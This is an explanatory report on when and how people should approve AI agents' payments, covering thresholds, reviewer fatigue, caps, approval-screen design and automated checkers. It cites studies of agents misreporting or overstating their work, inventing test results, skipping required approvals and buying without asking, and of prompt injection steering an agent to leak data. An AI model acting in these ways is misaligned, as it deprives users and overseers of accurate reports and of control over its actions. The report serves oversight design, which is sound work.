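A one-minute review by an employee who costs $30 an hour costs $0.50. If 0.5% of payments are bad, the threshold is about $133 for an approver who catches 75% of them and about $667 for one who catches 15%. Under this formula, an approver who misses more bad payments reviews fewer payments, because each review achieves less.

If the firm can usually recover half of a bad payment, less money is at risk, and the threshold at the 75% catch rate doubles to about $267. The threshold also depends on how likely a payment is to be bad. If 5% of payments to new suppliers are bad, the threshold for those payments is only about $13, so almost all of them are worth reviewing.

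This calculation ignores the good payments that the approver stops. Let *f* be the false rejection rate and *k* the cost of each wrong rejection, such as the time an employee spends explaining a late payment to a supplier. The threshold becomes:

*A* > [*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*] / (*p* × *d*)

With *f* at 2% and *k* at $20, false rejections add about $0.40 to the cost of each review. The threshold rises from $133 to about $239 for the better approver, and from $667 to about $1,197 for the worse one.

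The result changes more sharply if a wrong rejection costs a share of the payment instead of a fixed sum, as when a firm loses a discount or misses a favourable price. If that share is 5% and the false rejection rate is still 2%, the firm loses about 0.1% of the value of everything it reviews. The better approver saves 0.375% of that value, so review is still worthwhile for payments above about $181. The worse approver saves only 0.075%, which is less than the loss from wrong rejections, so review loses money at every amount and raising the threshold cannot help.

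### Why the catch rate depends on the threshold

The formula treats *d* as a fixed property of the approver. But a lower threshold means more requests, most of them harmless, and people tend to pay less attention after many similar, harmless requests (habituation).

Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, called the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of the 125 actions that the software sent to the reviewer.

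| Reviewer's capacity | Share sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending every action for review was less safe than sending about two thirds. This result comes from a model rather than a study of human reviewers, and Turan says it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also do not transfer to payments, because Turan labeled two thirds of the test actions dangerous, whereas bad payments are usually rare. Turan limits the argument to questions of judgment and excludes bank fraud, where a firm eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent and can measure whether people or software predict fraud better. Whether a holiday booking suits the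 family is closer to the kind of question Turan means.

Under the same fatigue curve, sending small payments for approval can make the approver miss more of the bad large ones. Suppose an agent proposes 50 payments of $4,000 and 150 of $40 in a day, mixed together, and each has a 0.5% chance of being bad. The approver has a capacity of 50. If only the large payments need approval, the approver catches all the bad ones among them, and the expected loss is $30 a day from the small payments. If the approver reviews all 200 in order of arrival, the average catch rate falls to about 48% and the expected loss rises to about $538, because the extra reviews prevent only $14 of loss on small payments while adding $522 on large ones.

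Most of this effect comes from the order of the queue. If the approver reviewed the large payments first, the small ones could not distract from them. Even then, the extra 150 reviews would not be worthwhile, because they would save about $9 and cost $75 at $0.50 each. Where payments cannot wait for sorting, the review cost *c* should include the loss each extra request causes by distracting the approver from the others.

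An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a bad request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a rule that sent 26% of routine actions to the reviewer withstood about twice as much harmless traffic as one that sent 88%, but both eventually failed.

### Caps, split payments and new payees

Raising the threshold gives the approver fewer requests to review but leaves more money unreviewed. At a threshold of $133, an agent that makes 1,000 payments of $130 in a day could lose $130,000 without anyone being asked to approve a payment. A cap on total spending limits that loss. Hsu and colleagues list caps on the size and speed of transactions among the controls on an agent's tools, along with expiring credentials.

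In a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, King Yew C proposes building such limits into the agent's authority. The authority would specify spending caps per transaction and per period, what the agent may do and with whom, an expiry date, the agent's identity, and when a person must approve again. Software would check all of these before a transaction is executed.

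The cap for a period guards against split payments, like the three $90 purchases in Kurady and colleagues' example. The firm has to decide which payments the running total includes. A total for each supplier catches an invoice split into three parts but not a purchase spread over three suppliers. A total for each agent misses spending divided between agents. A firm can keep several totals and escalate when a payment would exceed the cap on any of them.

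The period a cap covers also matters. With a cap of $2,000 per calendar day, an agent can spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this. Catching a large payment that is split up slowly requires a second cap over a longer period, perhaps a month. Longer periods produce more false alarms, because a regular supplier's ordinary invoices will eventually reach the limit.

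A frequency cap limits the number of payments rather than their total value. It helps against software faults that repeat small charges, since a hundred duplicate payments of ten cents would barely affect a spending total. The right limit depends on the agent's work. Three payments an hour may be suspicious for an agent that pays rent but normal for one that buys data.

When a payment reaches a cap, the software can deny it or send it to the approver. Sending it to the approver is more convenient, but the cap then protects the firm only as well as the approver does. A firm can use two caps, a lower one that triggers an approval request and a higher one that only someone outside the approval process can change.

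New payees need a separate rule because the amount is little help in judging whether the account is right. A rule that treats any unfamiliar account as a new payee, even for an existing supplier, would stop the altered invoice in RUSI's example at $48 as well as at $4,800. This is a simple version of the novelty factor in SAFR. Boksic notes that detecting unusual behaviour requires a record of normal behaviour, which many firms lack, but a new-payee rule requires only a list of verified accounts.

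An ordinary approver may be unable to tell whether the account is genuine, so their approval may not be enough. It is safer to hold the payment until someone has verified the account separately, as Microsoft's invoice agent does with new suppliers. The rule is less practical for a shopping agent, which may use a new shop for every purchase.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission reduces the number of approval requests, but it can commit far more money than the approver realises. Suppose an employee approves a $120 monthly bill for web hosting and lets the agent pay future bills from the same company without asking. If the permission allows up to $130 a month for a year, the employee has authorised up to $1,560. The firm should compare that total, rather than the first $120, with its approval threshold. If the permission has no end date, the firm cannot make this comparison because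 the total has no limit.

The limits that King Yew C proposes for an agent's authority also work for a single permission. For the hosting bill, the permission would cover one payment a month of up to $130 to the named company's verified account, for twelve months. If the price rose to $140, the agent would need new approval. A broader permission, such as "pay software bills", avoids more approval requests but lets the agent decide what counts as a software bill.

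A permission can also become riskier even if its wording stays the same. Hsu and colleagues observe that an agent's risk changes when its developer updates the model or it gains new tools or credentials, and that a deployment can expand beyond its limits without anyone deciding that it should. They propose that such changes should void existing evidence of the agent's reliability. By the same logic, a major change to the agent should suspend its standing permissions until someone renews them. Renewing hundreds at once would overwhelm the approver, so a firm could start with those that commit the most money.

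### When to ask during a task

The approval requests described so far come at the end of a task, just before payment. In a long task, the agent may have made a mistake much earlier. An agent that planned a holiday around the wrong weekend will have chosen flights, a hotel and a hire car before it asks to pay, and a rejection at that point wastes that work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked having to check only at the end. When they found a mistake, they usually went back to the start, checked the steps until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers used this pattern to build a model for deciding when the agent should ask the user to check.

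In the model, one wrong step spoils every later step. An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time has about a 59% chance of completing four steps without an error and a 34% chance of completing eight. Each check takes some of the user's time, but an error takes longer to fix the later it is caught, because there are more steps to search and redo. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time.

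The best checks are closer together where the agent is less reliable. In one example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, then 90%, 85% and 85% for the other three. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the algorithm places the next checks after steps two, three and five.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

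These results probably overstate the benefit for a reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the simulated agents completed only about a third of tasks without an error. When an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only take up time. The experiment also measured losses in seconds and involved no payments. An agent cannot reverse a settled bank transfer the way it can redo a shopping cart in a minute.

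For transactions, intermediate checks supplement the final approval. The holiday agent could confirm the dates before it searches for flights, then ask again before it pays. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work should consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Their participants did not always judge risk well. Some wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, although agents often failed at it.

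### Requests the agent chooses to make

A trigger rule can be an instruction to the agent, such as "ask before you buy anything", or a check in software that the agent cannot bypass. An instruction works only if the agent follows it. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, had bought eggs without asking its user first.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine agent systems and found that most ran whole tasks without stopping. Those that paused did so because they lacked something they needed to continue, such as a password or payment details, rather than to check their work so far. If a user had already stored a card, the agent would not pause for payment details.

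If an agent asks about 90% of bad transactions and the approver catches 75% of those, together they catch 67.5%, compared with 75% if the agent had asked about all of them. The 90% may be hard to achieve because the error that causes a bad transaction can also keep the agent from asking about it. An agent that has misread a shopping list, for example, has no particular reason to ask about the resulting purchase. Prompt injection is worse, since instructions that can change what an agent buys may also stop it from asking.

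Software can enforce the request by not giving the agent the power to pay, as the payment software does in the invoice example. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent platform should make prohibited classes of action unavailable in software, not merely forbid them in a policy. They warn that an agent's credentials may allow it to write even when the policy is "read-only".

Enforcement depends on where the check gets its information. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. The agent can produce a record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's calls to outside systems. The gateway has an advantage for payments because it can read the actual account and amount, which a compromised agent might misreport. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that an attack could fabricate a consistent description of an agent's actions. A gateway checks only the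 calls that pass through it, so the agent must have no other way to reach the payment system.

Requests that the agent chooses to make are still useful for questions that a fixed rule cannot cover. Payment software can check that a $900 hotel is within a $1,000 limit, but not how much the family wants to be near the beach. An agent that has read the family's messages might notice that the hotel conflicts with their wishes and ask. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, has separate categories for requests that a policy routes to a person, requests that an agent raises because it is uncertain, and requests that a threshold triggers. A firm that records this distinction could let the agent add requests to the enforced ones but never remove any.

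## What the approval request shows

An approver can judge a payment only from what the request shows or from what they take the time to look up. For the $4,800 invoice, a poor request might read like this (the supplier's name is invented):

> **Payment needs your approval.** Pay Marlow Cartons $4,800. The invoice matches the order and all checks passed. **Approve / Reject**

The request may be accurate, but it gives the employee little to check the payment against. It omits the bank account, the order, the manager's instruction and any earlier payments to the supplier. The assurance about the checks comes from the agent, whose work the employee is supposed to be checking.

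### What an approver needs to know

The approval request should include the original instruction in the requester's own words, so that the approver can check the payment against it. The approver also needs the exact payee, account, amount and date, and a way to see how the agent arrived at them. Payments that are harmless individually can together exceed a budget, so the request should show the combined effect of this payment and earlier ones. It should also show what is unknown. If the delivery note is missing and the request doesn't say so, the approver will probably assume that the goods arrived.

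European payment rules require that a person authorising a remote payment see the amount and the payee, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains. That may be enough for someone who chose the payee, but an agent's approver needs more. The researchers simulated an approver who reads the main fields and sometimes overlooks a discrepancy. The simulated approver accepted 20% of bad requests when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% when it showed every detail. These rates depend on assumptions about what people overlook, and some of the test actions were emails, for which a payee and an amount reveal very little.

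*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) sets out what a customer-service agent should tell a user who has a decision to make. This includes rules the user probably doesn't know about, and consequences such as amounts, timing and irreversible effects. For the invoice, the approval request should therefore show the date the money leaves and whether the bank could recall it.

Prompts that omit an action's consequences have already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed the command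 the agent wanted to run but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People post reports like these when something has gone wrong or when they have found a weakness, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

The researchers' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed their actual effects. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents that could see those effects undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Payment software also holds a draft payment aside, so an approval request can show its effects before any money moves. Unlike the file system, the payment software may be unable to reverse the payment after it is approved.

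### Why the facts should come from a trusted record

It is easiest to have the agent write the approval request, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight requires an independent basis for judgment, which an agent's account of its own work does not provide.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions taken. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions, too many for most readers to want to go through, but it is a problem that the agent chooses which ones to mention.

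Agents also make false statements. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Zhong and colleagues looked at how agents reacted after harming files or exposing them to an attack. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a shopping agent's log listed three items added to a cart that contained only two, and the participant who read the log believed it.

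More subtly, an agent may do the work but overstate what it accomplished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes this gap between the action an agent took and the broader outcome it reports. An invoice agent might confirm that the total matches the order, then report that the invoice is correct without having checked the tax or the account.

A trusted record avoids these problems because separate software keeps it and the agent cannot edit it. The software logs the agent's calls and the data they return, and it fills in the approval request from the pending payment. Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of request using 15 AI models as approvers. The models caught 30% of bad requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a version that software generated from the pending action. They also refused 16% of harmless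 requests in the software's version and none in the agent's. Most of those refusals were due to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages, and without them the figure would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well human approvers would do. But people also cannot notice a wrong account number if the request does not show it.

Showing the agent's explanation beside the recorded facts can undo the benefit of showing those facts. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is on the screen. Bad requests with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time, with or without the recorded facts. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Their own design keeps the explanation collapsed under a label marking it as untrusted until the approver opens it.

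A trusted record can still contain wrong information. If someone entered the wrong account in the supplier's file, the software will copy it into the request. If the request shows where each fact came from, the approver can at least check the source.

### When each step looks harmless

Accurate details of the pending action may not be enough if the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and report to an outside auditor, but to send "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The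 reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the file to its source rows and to the user's restriction.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. The four principles behind their proposed screen apply to the example as follows.

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen starts with the restriction exactly as the user wrote it.
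2. Bind to the exact action. It names the tool, file and recipient from the trusted record. If any of them changes after the review, the software checks again.
3. Compose the consequence. Directly above the buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge it.
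4. Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement, and any missing evidence appears as missing.

The researchers tested this screen against three simpler ones. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

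| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
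| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first interface and the third, but the median decision took more than twice as long and the work felt considerably harder.

The benefit of organising the same facts is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the screen may have had no effect. The evidence that the organised screen saved time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and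 an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

Organising the information did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with either interface, perhaps because a single statement compresses too much. Even with the best interface, they approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests. They had also known the task for only 20 minutes, and half the requests they saw were bad, so their results may differ from those of an accounts employee who sees one bad request a month.

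### Software that finds the combined effect

The volunteers in that study saw correct consequence statements, but in ordinary use software has to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records every call the agent makes and tracks which files came from which. It treats any new file the agent writes as if it may contain anything from the material used to write it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

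The researchers tested the monitor on 120 cases in which an action would break the user's restriction. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It found 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Without the links between files, it found 60.0% of cumulative ones. Without the user's restriction, it found 37.5% and raised three times as many false alerts. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the user asked for.

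The monitor can also block actions instead of informing a reviewer. In tests with hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent, blocking reduced the number of runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small open models, and the monitor had a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it found only 63.8% of cumulative violations.

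Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block the violations it recognises and send unknown cases to a person, naming the missing evidence. They have not tested this arrangement. It would not help with the seven violations the monitor missed, because a reviewer would receive no warning about them. A confident but wrong summary might even discourage the reviewer from looking further, and the researchers say this should be studied next.

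### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs of this problem in three studies of people checking an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lists each step an agent takes on the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

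The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps can still contain an error such as a wrong price.

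For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full display. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds on average to find it, down from 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements caused this. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met also received them. All of these differences are imprecise because the study had so few participants, but check marks in a payment request should at least depend on the trusted record.

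Watching an agent can also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and hidden terms. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The manipulation was avoided more often in supervised agent tasks than in tasks people did alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. For boxes ticked in advance, the avoidance rate was 33% when people worked alone and 80% when they supervised the agent.

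Greater awareness does not explain the gain, since participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected. Part of the gain also came from Operator itself, which Tang and colleagues chose because it avoided the most manipulations on its own. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study cannot show how often such caution would stop a good purchase.

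Many participants looked only where the agent looked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which is a reason to keep its explanation available, even if it is collapsed. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmation without evidence becomes "blind approvals". They recommend that requests show what the agent inspected and which options it considered. A purchase request, for example, could list two or three rejected products beside the chosen one.

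### A better request for the $4,800 invoice

Suppose the firm had already paid Marlow Cartons a $1,200 deposit on the order and the supplier forgot to deduct it. The invoice would still match the order and the delivery, so the poor request would look the same. A better request could look like this.

| Part | What the employee reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Match each invoice to an order and prepare payment for the due date." | Finance manager's message |
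| Payment | $4,800 to Marlow Cartons, account ending 2046, on 30 April. The bank may be unable to recall it. | Draft in the payment software |
| Account | The firm verified this account by phone in January. | Supplier file |
| How the agent got here | Invoice for 1,200 cartons; order for 1,200 at $4; warehouse received 1,200. | Links to the three documents |
| Not known | Whether the supplier has issued a credit for the deposit. | No credit note on file |
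| Combined effect | The firm paid a $1,200 deposit on this order on 9 March. This payment would bring the total to $6,000. The order is for $4,800. | Payment history |

The employee can now see the problem without searching for it. The request does not classify the $6,000 as a mistake, because the firm might have agreed to pay extra for something not listed in the order. The agent's explanation can go below the table in a collapsed, labelled section.

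This works only if the deposit's record identifies the order. If someone paid the deposit by card and entered no order number, the software could not connect the two payments, and the request would show a total of $4,800 with no sign that anything was missing.

### Responses other than yes and no

The employee who sees the $6,000 total needs an option besides approving or rejecting the payment. Rejecting it would leave a genuine bill unpaid, and approving it would overpay by $1,200. Four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also wanted alternatives to accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding a third option to modify the action, and showing clearly that the agent will wait if nobody responds.

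| Response | When it helps with the invoice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The extra $1,200 turns out to be correct | The firm may be unable to get the money back |
| Reject | The firm never ordered the cartons | Without a reason, the agent may propose the payment again |
| Edit | The supplier confirms the error, and the employee changes the amount to $3,600 | The employee can introduce a new mistake |
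| Ask for evidence | The employee wants to see the deposit's terms or a credit note | The payment waits, and the answer may be unreliable |
| Take over | The agent has confused two orders, and the employee prepares the payment | It takes the most time, and nobody else checks the result |

An edited payment is a new proposal, so it should go through the trigger rule and hard limits again. Otherwise an employee could add a zero and turn $3,600 into $36,000 without another check. If an employee takes over from the agent, the person who was going to check the payment is now preparing it, so a second employee should approve large amounts.

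Asking for evidence suits the invoice best, but it helps only if the approver knows what to ask for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents' work ran tests and looked at the results, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. The approval request can help by offering specific documents, such as the order's payment history, instead of an empty box for questions. The answer should come from those documents, because asking the agent whether it is sure may only produce another unsupported claim.

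Some products add a button that also approves similar future actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this option with an approver who accepts 30% of requests without reading them. In one scenario, the option raised the success rate of bad requests from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions. A standing permission should therefore have its own request, which shows the total amount the agent could commit under it.

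The labels on these options also have to be accurate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking and did not tell the user it had skipped the approval. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who relied on the same label for payments would expect to be asked about each one.

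### How much information is worth its cost

An approver who is shown too much information may stop reading it. Singapore's framework advises firms to keep requests "contextual and digestible", according to Conventus Law's summary, *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use ask for approval while the agent works. It concludes that none of the five kinds of safeguard it compared combines strong security with little effort for the user.

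The four-interface study allows a rough estimate of when the full log is worth its extra cost. Compared with the short description, the full log added 22.3 seconds to the median decision, which costs about $0.19 at $30 an hour. Reviewers also rejected 4.2 percentage points more of the legitimate requests, which adds about $0.83 per request if each wrong rejection costs $20 and 0.5% of payments are bad, as in the earlier examples. But they caught 22.5 percentage points more of the bad requests, which saves about 0.11% of the payment amount on average. The full log is therefore worthwhile for payments above about $900. For the $4,800 invoice, it saves $5.40 on average and costs about $1.

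Most of the cost comes from wrong rejections rather than reading time, so the result depends on which responses the approver can choose. If the approver could settle each of those doubts with a $2 question instead of a $20 rejection, the threshold would fall to about $240. These figures are fragile because the rise in wrong rejections is only five requests out of 120, and the calculation assumes that people would read as carefully in an office where 199 of every 200 payments are fine.

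A firm can show an overview and let the employee open the details, an arrangement that participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study wanted. For a small payment to a familiar supplier, the overview might contain only the payee, account, amount and running total. For the Marlow invoice, the overview should also include the $6,000 total and the missing credit note, because an employee who has to open a panel to find them may approve the payment before seeing them.

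## How often people catch a bad request, and what a second check adds

The better request for the Marlow invoice helps only if the employee notices the $6,000 total and acts on it. If a firm makes forty payments a day and 0.5% of them are bad, a bad payment arrives about once every five working days. On a day without one, an employee who clicks straight through gets the same result as one who checks every field, and finishes sooner.

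### Why attention declines

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on two related failures. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount contrary information. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow its wrong advice. Both affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

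Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use agents oversee them while pursuing their own goals. An accounts employee who approves payments between other jobs has the same divided attention. The agent also presents a complete proposal, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen creates similar extra work if accepting takes one click but rejecting means writing a reason and calling the supplier.

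It is less clear how strongly these effects apply to people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field, and the studies that found bias in a similar setup reported much weaker effects. Several of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. This is a reason for caution about any experiment with hired testers, including the largest one on agent approvals.

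### Catch rates and false rejections

A catch rate means little without a false rejection rate, because an approver who rejects everything catches every bad request. One who rejects a fifth of requests at random catches a fifth of the bad ones and wrongly stops a fifth of the good ones. An approver who becomes more suspicious without learning anything new will usually raise both rates.

The trade-off is easiest to see in an automated checker. This is software, often a second AI model, that reviews a proposed action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker in the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier actions, a fast filter answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the checking model reasons through the case and makes the final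 decision.

Anthropic measured error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. The last two rows of the table below apply those rates to 10,000 payments, 50 of them bad, using the miss rate for real actions.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
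| Miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Bad payments stopped, out of 50 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Good payments stopped, out of 9,950 | 846 | 40 |

The stricter setting would stop about five more bad payments and 806 more good ones. At $20 each, as in the earlier examples, the extra wrong rejections would cost about $16,100, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if the average bad payment exceeds about $3,100. A checker for payments would have different rates, and 52 cases are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. But when bad requests are rare, a small change in the false rejection rate affects far more payments than a large change in the catch rate.

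### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people with the checker. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment and approve the agent's commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

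The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The checker's rate stayed about the same throughout.

The fall fits habituation, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start. Their early catch rate of about 17% was already below the 20% floor that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

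Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the testers rejected. Someone who rejected 13.6% of requests at random would have had the same catch rate, so the result does not show whether the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The company also has an interest in the comparison, since it published the results to explain why it was making the checker the default for most subscribers.

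In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than constant requests for approval. Willison notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection in particular. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. For payments, that would mean limits like those on the T4 agent described earlier.

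### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

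Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If a share *p* of requests are bad, an approver with catch rate *d* and false rejection rate *f* approves this share of all requests:

Approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

When 0.5% of requests are bad (*p* = 0.5%), an approver who catches all of them has an approval rate only half a percentage point lower than one who catches none, if both reject the same share of good requests. So a firm whose employees approve 99% of payments can't tell from that figure whether they are careful. An approver who wants to look careful can also lower their approval rate by rejecting good payments.

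The rejected plans are better evidence that users pay attention to some requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they still have an opinion about how to do it. The 39% adds support for intermediate checks, such as confirming a holiday's dates before the agent searches for flights. It does not measure how well people spot danger, because someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach.

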